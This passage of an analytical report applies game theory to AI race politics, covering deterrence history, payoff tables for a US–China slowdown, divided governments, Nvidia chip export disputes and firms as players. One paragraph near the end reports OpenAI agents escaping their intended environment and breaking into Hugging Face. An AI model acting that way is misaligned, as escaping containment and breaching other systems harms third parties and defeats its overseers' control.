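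Even the idea of stability may owe less to game theory than people suppose. The historian Benjamin Wilson traces it to Schelling's training as a Keynesian economist who modeled national income and spending. Schelling's 1958 paper on surprise attack begins with a payoff table but drops it halfway through for a model in which each side keeps adjusting to the other's fear of attack, much as income and spending adjust to each other in an economy. Deterrence is stable in this model if a sudden scare dies down instead of feeding on itself. Wilson also finds that other strategists quickly used the idea of stability to justify the weapons deployments they already preferred. Schelling told an interviewer in 2007 that he had learned more about strategic behaviour from Greek history and watching salesmen than from studying game theory.

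Some historians doubt that any theory of deterrence had much effect on nuclear policy. The usual references for this view are Bruce Kuklick's *Blind Oracles* (2006) and Francis Gavin's *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012). The arms control agreements of 1972 are a good test because people often credit them to the doctrine of stability. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, declassified records show that President Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the doctrine's main principles. Sent counts Kuklick among the writers who hold Schelling partly responsible for the Vietnam War, though that is a separate question from his influence on nuclear policy.

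Emery disagrees about the overall picture and thinks game-theoretic modelling came to dominate how Americans framed the Cold War. Much of the dispute is about what counts as game theory. Officials adopted a vocabulary of signals, credibility and stability, and some of it came from people who knew the mathematics. But nobody in the episodes above solved a game and then acted on the solution. The case that game theory was influential is therefore stronger if the term covers a way of talking about rivals than if it means only calculation.

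### Whether the method or the model was at fault

Some of the fiercest critics at the time were game theorists. Anatol Rapoport, who ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma at the University of Michigan, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists had no sound basis for the values and probabilities they assigned to nuclear war, and that treating such a war as a problem of strategy pushed moral questions aside. He took the prisoner's dilemma as a warning about what happens when each side calculates only its own advantage. Oskar Morgenstern, who had founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought ideas like Schelling's would be "dangerous should they have an influence on policy". *Deadly Logic* (1966), by the political scientist Philip Green, accused deterrence theorists of presenting political and moral choices as technical findings.

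These criticisms were mostly about how strategists used their models. In 2014 the economist Alexander Field argued more broadly that game theory offers little guidance about conflict. He treated the nuclear rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the dominant choice. Von Neumann had wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union first. Since neither country attacked, Field concluded that deterrence had worked because people are not entirely rational.

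Zagare replies that Field used the wrong game. In a two-by-two prisoner's dilemma, a country that waits and is attacked cannot respond, yet deterrence depends on the threat of a response. Zagare keeps the same ranking of outcomes, with 4 for victory, 3 for peace, 2 for nuclear war and 1 for defeat, but lets the attacked country choose whether to retaliate. It gets 2 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, so it retaliates. An attacker who foresees this expects 2 from attacking rather than 4.

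| | B waits, but retaliates if attacked | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits, but retaliates if attacked** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Peace is now an equilibrium, because a country that attacked would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, but both countries prefer peace. Zagare gets this result without assuming that either country has become kinder or less rational.

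The extra move doesn't help if the game is chicken, which Schelling usually started from. In chicken, war is worse than defeat, so a country under attack would do better not to retaliate, and its threat to retaliate is not believable. Schelling answered that seeming less than fully rational can help a leader. Zagare objects that leaders in this account are rational when someone threatens them but irrational when they threaten someone else, and that a theory with that much freedom can explain any outcome. He also cites statistical studies of international conflict that cast doubt on Schelling's bargaining tactics.

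Zagare argues that the peace of the Cold War didn't refute game theory, just as a bridge that collapses because of a bad design doesn't discredit engineering. He is right, but his own game has one equilibrium with peace and another with war, so it would have been consistent with either outcome. Engineers can load a bridge until it fails and then correct the design, but nobody can rerun the Cold War to find out whether the missing explanation for the peace was retaliation or luck.

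Analysts of AI politics can still use Zagare's procedure, which is to add the most important move that the table leaves out and solve the game again. Suppose that, in the RAND example with c = 5, each country could detect the other's acceleration and match it before falling behind. It would match, because it gets 65 from a race and only 53 from restraining alone. The country that accelerated first would then get 65 instead of 77, which is less than the 70 it would have had under mutual restraint. Mutual restraint therefore becomes an equilibrium, even though the payoffs are still those of the original prisoner's dilemma.

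If the response came late, the first country would keep part of the 12-point difference between 77 and 65. Restraint would survive only if that country kept fewer than 5 of those points. A modeller would therefore want to know how quickly each government could notice a secret acceleration and catch up, which is easier to answer than whether AI politics "is" a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling expected the bombing of North Vietnam to produce results within weeks, but it went on for years. Anyone who uses a model to recommend pressure should therefore write down beforehand what response they expect, by what date, and which assumption they will give up if it doesn't come. This applies, for example, to an adviser who wants to tighten export controls to push a rival towards an agreement.

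## Deciding whether the model should clarify or predict

Writing down an expected response in advance makes sense for someone using a model to forecast, but people also use models to find out what they disagree about, and that use should be judged differently. Suppose an American official fills in the RAND table with a colleague who opposes a slowdown. Each should enter numbers they believe, even if those numbers turn out to be wrong, and the exercise succeeds if they find the assumption they disagree about. If the official then uses the table to forecast what Beijing will do, the numbers have to describe Beijing accurately, and the forecast has to be better than a simple guess.

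### Metaphors, models and fables

Snidal (1985), in *The Game Theory of International Politics*, separates four ways of using a game: as a metaphor, an analogy, a model or a theory. A metaphor has only loose rules for matching parts of the game to parts of the world. "The AI race" is a metaphor because people can use the phrase without deciding where the finish line is or what the winner gets. Adding mathematics doesn't make these rules stricter. Snidal's example is a 1967 paper that described arms rivalry with the equations for the motion of springs, an approach he considers sophisticated but fruitless.

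An analogy matches the parts of one case one by one with those of a better-known case, as when scholars compare great powers to the few large firms that dominate a market. A model has a logical structure of its own, so its builder must keep assumptions and conclusions consistent and may reach conclusions nobody expected. The RAND example is a model in this sense, since few people would guess without the algebra that a shared cost of 13 is enough to change the game when winning is worth 60 more than coming second.

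A theory adds reasons for thinking that the model fits some part of the world. Snidal points out that a model of waves can serve for both water and light, and that the equations of an arms race can describe something quite different in thermodynamics. The mathematics alone doesn't determine what a model describes. A theory of the AI race would have to explain why governments value a lead in AGI as they do, and what would make them value it less.

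In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2006) compares models to fables, which draw on real life but have limited scope and aren't meant to be tested. He thinks a good model can still have enormous influence by changing the ideas and conventions that shape how people think, rather than through advice or forecasts. Years later, he wrote that he had never seen a model as something that could be "tested, verified or calibrated".

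On this view, the prisoner's dilemma is a story about how sensible people can fail to act on a shared interest. But a fable can influence people even when it doesn't fit their situation. If officials in Washington and Beijing have learned from it that rivals always race, each will expect the other to race, and if they are in a stag hunt, that expectation is enough to cause a race. Rubinstein similarly suspected that his own teaching pushed students towards a way of thinking he didn't much like.

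Even a very simple model can yield predictions of a limited kind. Dowding and Lenine, in *Models, Conceptual and Predictive*, distinguish scientific predictions, which have the form "if these conditions hold, expect this", from forecasts of particular events. The prisoner's dilemma gives a scientific prediction. If players have the preferences and choices it describes, they will end up with a result worse for both than another they could have reached. The game doesn't show whether two particular governments meet those conditions, so a forecaster has to establish that separately. Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, complained that writers on international cooperation skipped this step, taking preferences as given and not asking how often prisoner's dilemmas occur.

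Dowding and Lenine also report that when experimenters found more cooperation than the game predicts, game theorists answered that the subjects must have had different preferences or misunderstood the rules. This answer defends the mathematics, but a forecaster who gives it no longer has a prediction of how the subjects will behave.

### The dispute over rigour in security studies

In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, published in *International Security*, Walt (1999) judged recent formal models of war and peace by their precision and consistency, originality, and empirical support. He agreed that mathematics helps with precision and consistency, but thought the added rigour had brought little new insight. For example, one elaborate model of crisis bargaining led to the conclusion that states don't start a crisis when they believe the other side has a big advantage.

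Walt also found little testing of formal models. By his count, four journals published 89 articles with formal models between 1989 and 1998, and only 35 of them included systematic evidence. Without evidence, readers had no way to choose between models that disagreed. In one model, war required some kind of uncertainty, while in another, deterrence could fail without any misperception. He concluded that people can build a model to produce any result they want.

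The tests that did exist could be very easy to pass. *War and Reason* (1992), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, has a model with eight possible outcomes, including negotiation, war and one side's acquiescence. To test the predictions of acquiescence, they checked only whether acquiescence happened when the model predicted it and didn't happen otherwise. If the model predicted negotiation and war broke out, the case counted as a success because there had been no acquiescence. One such test grouped 442 cases in a category that mixed these wrong predictions with correct ones.

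The book also argues that democracies are inclined to strike first against non-democracies. One of its examples is democratic Turkey, which used force against Greece over Cyprus in 1974 but not in 1967. Greece was under military rule in both crises, so the type of government can't explain the difference. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman replied that the dictatorship had faced constraints "more typical of a democracy". Walt objected that they were tailoring the evidence to fit the theory.

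Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow were among several modellers who answered Walt. In *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, they put consistency ahead of his other standards because any conclusion follows from a theory that contradicts itself, so no evidence can count against it. They note that Kenneth Waltz described international politics both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a contest in which one state's gain is another's loss. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but never in a two-player contest of that kind. They also admit that a surprising result in one of their own articles came from a mathematical error, which came to light because they had stated every assumption.

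Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compares formal models to an accounting standard because they make an argument easier for its author and readers to inspect. One of his examples is Walt's own article, which treated the cost of fighting as essentially the same thing as the balance between attack and defence. Suppose that winning a war is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and fighting costs a state k either way. If a state has a 60% chance of winning when it attacks and a 50% chance when the other side attacks, attacking is worth 0.6 − k and being attacked is worth 0.5 − k. The advantage of attacking is 0.1 for any value of k, so war can become far more costly without favouring the defender. Powell allows that Walt may have had another definition in mind, but readers could not tell which.

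Other defenders, such as Niou and Ordeshook (1999) in *Return of the Luddites*, conceded more. They accepted that some modellers pursue formalism for its own sake and that researchers rarely test competing models against each other. But according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A New Science of Politics?*, they also dismissed much informal work as "mere journalism" until formal theorists give it a scientific basis. That dismissal is hard to reconcile with the history of nuclear deterrence. Walt traces the founding ideas of deterrence to Bernard Brodie's reading of history and Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, counted the methods used in six journals from 1994 to 1998 and concluded that Walt's fear of formal theory taking over the field was unfounded.

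Walt and Powell both cited the share of formal articles that included systematic tests, about 40%. Walt took this to show that testing was not central to formal work, while Powell drew the opposite conclusion. Neither gave the share for informal research, so the figure doesn't show whether modellers test less than their colleagues. Powell called the two articles "exercises in rhetoric" and admitted that both men had picked examples that suited them.

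The modellers have the better case when a model is meant to clarify an argument. Powell's subtraction exposed an ambiguity that readers of Walt's prose could easily have missed, and he needed no data about wars to do it. Walt's case is stronger when models are used for forecasts and advice. He quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought a theory should not guide policy until it helps people understand what they can observe. Powell reasonably replies that early models in a series often come without tests, but that gives an official no reason to act on one.

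### Finding the disagreement in an argument about a pause

Suppose Ruth wants the United States to pause accelerated AI work if China promises to do the same, and Daniel is against it. The pause is what the RAND example calls restraint, so slower and safer development would continue. Ruth thinks Daniel doesn't take the danger seriously, and Daniel thinks Ruth is naive about China. They each fill in the table on their own.

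| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Value of building AGI first (A) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of coming second (B) | 40 | 40 |
| Shared cost if either accelerates (c) | 20 | 20 |
| Probability that China restrains (q) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of arriving first after restraining alone (x) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gain from accelerating, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) | 12 | 24 |
| q times c | 15 | 15 |
| Better choice | Restrain | Accelerate |

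Daniel and Ruth were wrong about each other. They agree about the danger and about China's reliability, and differ only on x, the chance that a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still arrives first. Daniel thinks it has almost no chance, while Ruth thinks it has a fair one. With his estimate, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and with hers it is a stag hunt. If they had argued about which game it really was, they would have been arguing about x without mentioning it.

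Restraint is better when q times c, which is 15 for both of them, exceeds g. Since g is 60 times (0.5 − x), that happens when x is above 0.25. Either of them would change their mind if x turned out to be on the other side of 0.25, so they only have to agree on which side it is on, not on its exact value.

Daniel and Ruth need evidence about how much Chinese progress depends on American work. If American companies stopped rivals from copying their models' outputs and Chinese progress then slowed sharply, Daniel would have a reason to raise his estimate, because a country that depends on the leader's work would find it harder to pull ahead once the leader slowed down. If Chinese progress continued as before, Ruth would have a reason to lower hers. Since progress can slow for many reasons, they should agree beforehand how large a change would count and over what period.

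The exercise can fail in ways that are easy to miss. If Daniel would still oppose the pause with x at 0.3, x was not his real reason. He may think that delaying AI's benefits is harmful in itself. The RAND table leaves out that harm, so the two should add a term for it. People can also choose a number to justify a position they already hold. Ruth and Daniel can guard against this by writing down their estimates before either calculates the threshold.

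Most real opponents would disagree about the values of several terms. They can swap their values one term at a time and see which swaps change the recommendation. If swapping their values for A never changes it, they can postpone their argument about A.

### What a forecast of a race has to rule out

Dowding and Lenine agree with the philosopher Karl Popper that a theory's content is what it rules out. A forecaster who uses the RAND table therefore has to state a range for each term, the actions that will count as restraining or accelerating, a date, and the outcomes that would prove the forecast wrong.

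A model can rule out very little when the estimated range for a parameter is wide. Suppose g is 12 and the forecaster puts c between 5 and 20. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium throughout that range, and mutual restraint is also an equilibrium whenever c is above 12. The forecaster has therefore ruled out neither a race nor a joint slowdown. Walt made a similar complaint about models with several equilibria. He argued that when analysts bring in culture or institutions to explain which equilibrium the players reach, those factors, rather than the model, explain the outcome.

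The RAND table does exclude one outcome for every positive value of g and c. In the model, a country can't keep restraining while it knows that its rival is accelerating, because accelerating would give it a higher payoff. If a government knowingly held back for years while its rival accelerated, that would be evidence against the model, or at least against the assumption that coming first is worth more than coming second. A short period of one-sided restraint would be weak evidence, because the government might have misjudged its rival.

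Racing is much weaker evidence, because almost every model of a race allows for it. Suppose an observer thinks that the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the stag hunt are equally likely to describe the United States and China. A race is certain in the first two games, and the observer gives it an 80% chance in a stag hunt because the governments trust each other little. After seeing a race, the observer should raise the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to only 36%. The response to a serious offer of a slowdown with thorough inspections would be more revealing, since a government in deadlock would refuse and one in a stag hunt would have good reason to accept.

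Analysts can also defend almost any forecast by adjusting the payoffs or the labels afterwards. Snidal cites a critique of election researchers who explained why people vote by adding a payoff for doing their duty as citizens. An analyst of AI could similarly explain any unexpected restraint by deciding that the government must have cared about its reputation. If both countries built more data centres and tightened their safety rules, an analyst could cite the data centres to defend a forecast of a race, or the rules to defend a forecast of restraint.

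Even a forecast with fixed labels needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest baseline is that next year will look like this year. If a race model and that baseline both predict more racing, a year of racing can't show that the model has added anything.

### When a clarifying model passes for a forecast

The easiest sign to spot is a missing range for the payoffs. The suggestion in the RAND study's preface that incentives will keep favouring acceleration is a forecast of this kind, since the study assigns no values to its payoff variables. Roussel and colleagues give a figure for the risk of catastrophe, so a reader who thinks the risk is lower can see what changes.

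Another sign is that every outcome seems to fit the model. If an author would treat a continuing race as proof that the incentives favour racing, and a slowdown as proof that the incentives had changed, no event could count against the claim. A reader can ask the author what would have to happen by the end of next year for the model to look wrong. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer if the author is using the table only to clarify a disagreement, but not if the author is making a forecast.

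Policy advice deserves the most suspicion when it rests on the name of the game, because games with the same name can call for opposite policies. With g at 12, the game is a stag hunt whether c is 13 or 60, but a government needs 92% confidence in its rival in the first case and only 20% in the second. An adviser who recommends a deal "because this is a stag hunt" has left out how confident the government must be for the deal to be worth the risk. Advice to race "because this is a prisoner's dilemma" is similarly incomplete if the adviser hasn't considered how quickly each country could detect and match the other's acceleration.

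## Checking whether each state acts as one player

Ruth and Daniel could each fill in the RAND table because each had one set of estimates. A government employs thousands of people whose estimates differ, but the table allows only one number per outcome for the United States. An analyst who enters 70 for mutual restraint and 62 for accelerating alone assumes that the United States compares those outcomes as a single person would.

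Assigning numerical payoffs to a state's outcomes also assumes that its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers one outcome to a second, and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that treating a government as one rational actor implies transitive preferences. But a group's preferences can be intransitive even if each member's are transitive.

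### Three agencies and no common ranking

Suppose three agencies help decide whether a government will race (R), sign a treaty with inspections (T), or agree to informal restraint without inspections (I).

| Agency | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | I | R | T |
| Security | R | T | I |
| Foreign ministry | T | I | R |

Each ranking makes sense. Commerce wants a calmer market but no inspectors in its companies' data centres. Security would rather win a race, but if it can't race, it wants inspectors, because a rival could break an informal promise. The foreign ministry wants a treaty and fears a race most.

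Commerce and security prefer R to T, security and the foreign ministry prefer T to I, and commerce and the foreign ministry prefer I to R. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. An analyst cannot put this government in a payoff table as one player, because R's payoff would have to be higher than T's, T's higher than I's, and I's higher than R's, which is impossible.

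The government's choice then depends on the order in which officials compare the options. If they compare T with I first, T wins and then loses to R. If they start with R and T, R wins and then loses to I. If they start with I and R, I wins and then loses to T. The option that comes up last always wins, so each agency could get its favourite by arranging the order. An outsider who saw this government racing might conclude that it preferred racing, although the same officials would have signed a treaty if they had compared the options in a different order.

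Cycles like this need not be common. If three agencies ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce one. Cycles also do not arise when everyone judges the options on a single scale. Ordered by how tightly they bind the government, the options here are R, I, T. Security causes the cycle by ranking the middle option last. If it ranked them R, I, T, informal restraint would beat both alternatives, and the majority ranking would be I, R, T. An analyst should therefore look for a group that prefers either extreme to the compromise, as hawks may if they regard unverified restraint as a trap.

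The majority prefers an informal understanding to racing, and racing to a treaty. A table with only "restrain" and "accelerate" hides this ranking because it counts both the understanding and the treaty as "restrain".

Even without a cycle, it can be unclear which number to enter. Suppose all three agencies accept that g is 12 and q is 0.75 in the RAND example, but estimate the shared cost c at 5, 10 and 60. Restraint is better when q times c exceeds 12. The products are 3.75, 7.5 and 45, so two of the three agencies would accelerate. But the average of their estimates is 25, which gives a product of 18.75 and favors restraint. The right number depends on how the government makes decisions, and better evidence about the danger would not settle that.

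### How a government arrives at a move

Most analysts explain a government's action by finding a goal that would make it a sensible choice for the nation. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares these analysts to someone who watches a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer assumes there is one player, but several organisations might be moving their own pieces by routine, or several people might share control of the pieces and bargain over each move. Allison called the last possibility bureaucratic politics. In his account, officials' priorities depend partly on the posts they hold, and the result is often one that none of them intended.

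During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was drawn to a "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missile sites. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as mobile and prepared a much larger bombardment, and a general told Kennedy that a surgical strike could not be guaranteed to be more than 90% effective. Partly for that reason, Kennedy chose a blockade. Civilian experts then found that moving the missiles took six days, and the surgical strike became an option again. In game theory terms, the Air Force, one organisation within the government, had removed one of the president's options before he chose.

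The Navy may also have departed from the choice Kennedy did make, whereas a payoff table assumes that each player's chosen move is carried out. By most accounts, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to think. Allison inferred from the location of one boarding that the ships had probably stayed on their original line, although he admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative.

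Sometimes a country even holds back without anyone having decided to. Jervis cites a 1986 *New York Times* report that an Air Force delay was keeping the United States within an arms limit agreed in 1979.

Jervis's main objection to the game models is that they take preferences as given, which is a problem even when a government's officials all agree. The officials may start talks with one ranking of outcomes and finish with another, because they have learned something or because a new technology has changed what they want. Jervis mentions the unitary-actor assumption only in a note, since he thought the debate about it was already well known. An analyst can deal with a changing ranking by drawing a new payoff table for each period, but this doesn't help if the government has no ranking, because the analyst then has no payoffs to put in the tables.

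### Agreements that have to survive at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates both with foreign governments and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. A deal has to be acceptable at both levels. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to approve or carry out a deal, from a two-thirds vote in the US Senate to the cooperation of a trade union. He calls all the deals that a side would ratify its "win-set".

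Suppose negotiators score AI inspections from 0, for none, to 10, for inspectors in every data centre. China's leaders can get anything up to 6 accepted at home, and the US Senate will accept anything from 4 upwards, so a treaty at 4, 5 or 6 is possible. If the Senate insists on at least 5, the American negotiator gains from having less freedom, because the Chinese side can no longer hold out for 4. If the Senate insists on at least 7, there is no treaty, even if both leaders would have signed at 5. A payoff table that treats each country as one player would still show that both prefer a deal.

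A government can also break an agreement without meaning to. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and one of his examples is Congress's refusal to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had already agreed to give up. In the RAND example, q therefore has to reflect both whether the rival's leaders intend to restrain and whether they can make their own side comply. Suppose Washington gives an 80% chance to the first and, if they do intend it, a 70% chance to the second. Then q is 0.56, just below the 0.60 needed when c is 20. Assurances about the leaders' good faith could raise only the first figure, so even complete trust in their intentions would raise q to only 0.70.

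Divisions within a state can also make cooperation easier, which a model with unitary actors would miss. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth, and the United States to free its oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. Foreign pressure helped these minorities win arguments they had been losing. The German chancellor posed as reluctant while letting others push him into a policy he privately favoured. An analyst who asked only what "Germany" wanted might have concluded that no deal was possible.

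### What the United States wanted to do about Nvidia's chips

Advanced AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, are a good test because many parts of the US government have a view on selling them to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It allowed them again in July, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026). In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. According to a House committee's figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026.

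One person could have made these reversals after learning something, in response to lobbying, or to use the chips as leverage in trade talks, so they don't prove that the government was divided. These reversals fit Jervis's point about changing preferences at least as well as Allison's about competing officials.

The dispute over Megaspeed is better evidence of division, because officials wanted different things at the same time. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms remote access to computing power. US investigators suspect it of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China, though the company has said there is no evidence of that. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured adding Megaspeed to an export control list. But Commerce "has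 the pen", he said (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had resisted for a year because of concerns about escalating the trade war with China. Their sources are anonymous, and officials in a quarrel like this have reasons to blame one another. Bessent's remarks show that the departments were split, but not why Commerce held out. They also don't show a preference cycle, since four bodies apparently agreed, but this majority didn't control the list.

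Bessent also said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But eleven months earlier, Trump had announced the sale to China of the H200, the H100's more powerful successor. An analyst who took the president's wishes as the American ranking would still have had to decide which version to believe.

Three days after those remarks, Commerce issued a rule restricting chip sales to certain third-party data centres abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). By the end of that week, Bessent was satisfied that the right restrictions were in place.

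The department that decides on chip licences can also change the game. If chip sales helped China to race, they would lower x, America's chance of still arriving first if it alone showed restraint. A fall in x from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise g from 12 to 18. With c at 20, Washington would then need to be 90% confident of Chinese restraint instead of 60%, because of a licensing decision that other departments might have opposed.

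### Reading Chinese policy from the outside

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" security risks in its chips, according to Caixin Global's *US eases restrictions on Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). After the US reopened sales of the H20, the Chinese government reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it and pushed them towards domestic chips, according to Channels TV's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Yet by late December, Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s.

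The orders suggest that companies and regulators wanted different things, but they reveal little about divisions inside the state. The leadership may have had one plan, to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, or a regulator worried about security may have prevailed over officials who wanted Chinese AI companies to have the best hardware. Either could have produced the same moves. Foreign analysts of Chinese policy are often like Allison's viewer, watching the pieces move on a screen. By contrast, a cabinet secretary eventually described the American quarrel on television, after it had gone on for months.

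A state whose internal divisions are harder to see is not necessarily more unified. Putnam criticised a model of the Cold War in which the American president worried about opinion at home while Soviet leaders faced no domestic constraint. He also pointed out that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. Ministries, local governments or party bodies in China could similarly obstruct an AI agreement without holding a vote.

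Analysts who can't observe how the Chinese government makes decisions should run the model with several possible Chinese preference rankings. Signs of division would include contradictory orders from two ministries, a province subsidising data centres that Beijing was trying to limit, or a party body reversing a ministry's announcement.

### When one player is good enough

Allison himself thought the unitary assumption was useful for many purposes. He chose the missile crisis because the assumption should have fit it especially well, since a few people were making decisions under an extreme threat. Leaders can impose a ranking in calmer times too. Trump announced the H200 policy on 8 December 2025, and a Commerce rule followed 36 days later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

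But governments can be divided even in a crisis. Putnam cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the crises studied. They concluded that understanding the bargaining inside governments significantly improved predictions of the outcome.

More detailed models have problems too. Bendor and Hammond found Allison's bureaucratic model too complex in some ways, and thought many of his hypotheses were only loosely connected to his assumptions. If a model includes enough officials and bargaining, an analyst can use it to explain any result afterwards. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a rational actor in their model of a moratorium. They acknowledge that American parties compete in four-year election cycles and may sacrifice long-term national interests, but warn that adding such details can make a model harder to understand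 and less widely applicable.

Treating a state as one player is reasonable when the people who matter agree on the comparison that determines the game, even if they disagree about everything else. With g at 12, officials who put c at 15, 30 and 60 all see a stag hunt. They would need very different levels of confidence in the rival, but all of them would keep to a joint slowdown if they expected the rival to do the same. The assumption is also reasonable when one person can decide and others will carry out the decision, as long as that person stays in office and doesn't change course.

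Whether a state can be treated as one player also depends on what the model is for. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) begins with the outcry in Washington over the H200 chip, then treats each country as a single hunter in a stag hunt. This simplification is enough to show gains both countries could share, but a forecast of whether either government will pursue them needs to include the people who protested.

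### A test for "the US prefers"

Before entering an American payoff, an analyst can take four steps.

1. Replace "prefers" with a comparison of two specific outcomes, such as a joint slowdown with inspections and an American lead without one.
2. List everyone who could block, delay or rewrite the policy each outcome requires. For a treaty, this includes the Senate.
3. Write down how each of them ranks the two outcomes, relying on votes, orders and budgets more than on speeches. Repeat this for every pair of outcomes in the table and check for a cycle.
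4. Change who drafts the rule, which option comes up last, or who wins the next election, and see whether the result changes.

If US decision-makers all rank the outcomes the same way, or if the model's result stays the same under their different rankings, "the US prefers" is a safe abbreviation. Otherwise, the analyst should run the model once for each plausible ranking and report whether the recommendation changes.

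In early November 2026, the claim that the US preferred to put Megaspeed on the export control list would have failed at the fourth step. By Bessent's account, four of the five bodies involved preferred to list the company, but Commerce controlled the list and Megaspeed wasn't on it. If Treasury had controlled the list, Megaspeed would probably have been added months earlier. The analyst should therefore model what Commerce was likely to do.

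## Adding firms as players

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to carry out any agreement to slow AI development, but they are private companies with their own investors and their own reasons to hurry. Models that treat countries as the players usually leave these firms out. RAND's model does so by assuming that countries guide their firms.

### A firm that bears a tenth of the cost

Suppose one company builds all of America's most advanced AI, and let c be 60 and g be 12. A catastrophe would hurt people throughout the country, but the company's owners would bear only part of the loss because they can't lose more than their investment. Let the company's share be a tenth of c, or 6. For simplicity, assume g is the same for the company and the country, so each gains 12 from accelerating before counting the danger.

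Suppose also that Washington is certain China will restrain. With the earlier values (A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3), the government gets 60 from restraining and 12 from accelerating, so it restrains. The company gets 6 from restraining and 12 from accelerating, so it accelerates.

| Outcome | United States | Its company |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides restrain | 70 | 70 |
| American side accelerates alone | 22 | 76 |
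| American side restrains alone | −2 | 52 |
| Both sides accelerate | 10 | 64 |

The government is in a stag hunt and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma, although they face the same rival and agree about the technology. Even when both are sure that China will slow down, they disagree about whether to do the same at any value of c between 12 and 120. New evidence of danger could therefore persuade the government to slow down without changing what the company wants.

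If Washington can't stop the company from accelerating, Beijing should expect the American side to accelerate, and should accelerate too. Each country then gets a payoff of 10 instead of 70, even though both governments wanted restraint and each knew the other did.

Washington could discourage acceleration with a penalty. The company gains 6 by accelerating, so any penalty above 6 is enough if the company is certain to be caught. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 24. The penalty also has to be larger if the company trusts China less. At q = 0.5, the company gains 9 by accelerating, while the government still prefers restraint because half of 60 is more than 12.

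The simplification about g matters a great deal here, because customers, workers and tax collectors would receive some of the value of AGI, and the company might keep much less than its country gains. If it received a tenth of g as well as a tenth of c, it would compare 1.2 with 6 and restrain. With these numbers, the company departs from the government's choice only if it keeps more than half of g. But it may also fear losing to another American company, which would raise the first company's g. A modeller therefore needs to estimate the company's share of both the gain and the damage.

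Companies can bear a large share of some kinds of damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An accident that everyone can trace to one company threatens its reputation and exposes it to lawsuits. The company is likely to bear a smaller share when nobody can trace the harm, or when the harm is many times what the company is worth.

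### Regulators and companies taking turns

A penalty works only if the company stays where the government can collect it. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the regulating country. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad.

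Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable to it, and offered the service in Europe as well. A US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails that it stored in Europe. Congress closed that gap in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers data held by US-based companies wherever they store it.

Companies respond after seeing a rule, so a government has to consider their likely response when writing it, which gives companies' threats some force. They can threaten to leave, as Google and Meta left China, or to withhold products, as Apple and Meta have done with AI models in Europe. When several governments are involved, a company can also reward the one with the weakest rules by bringing it jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues count this as a form of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry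 they oversee, and give Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example.

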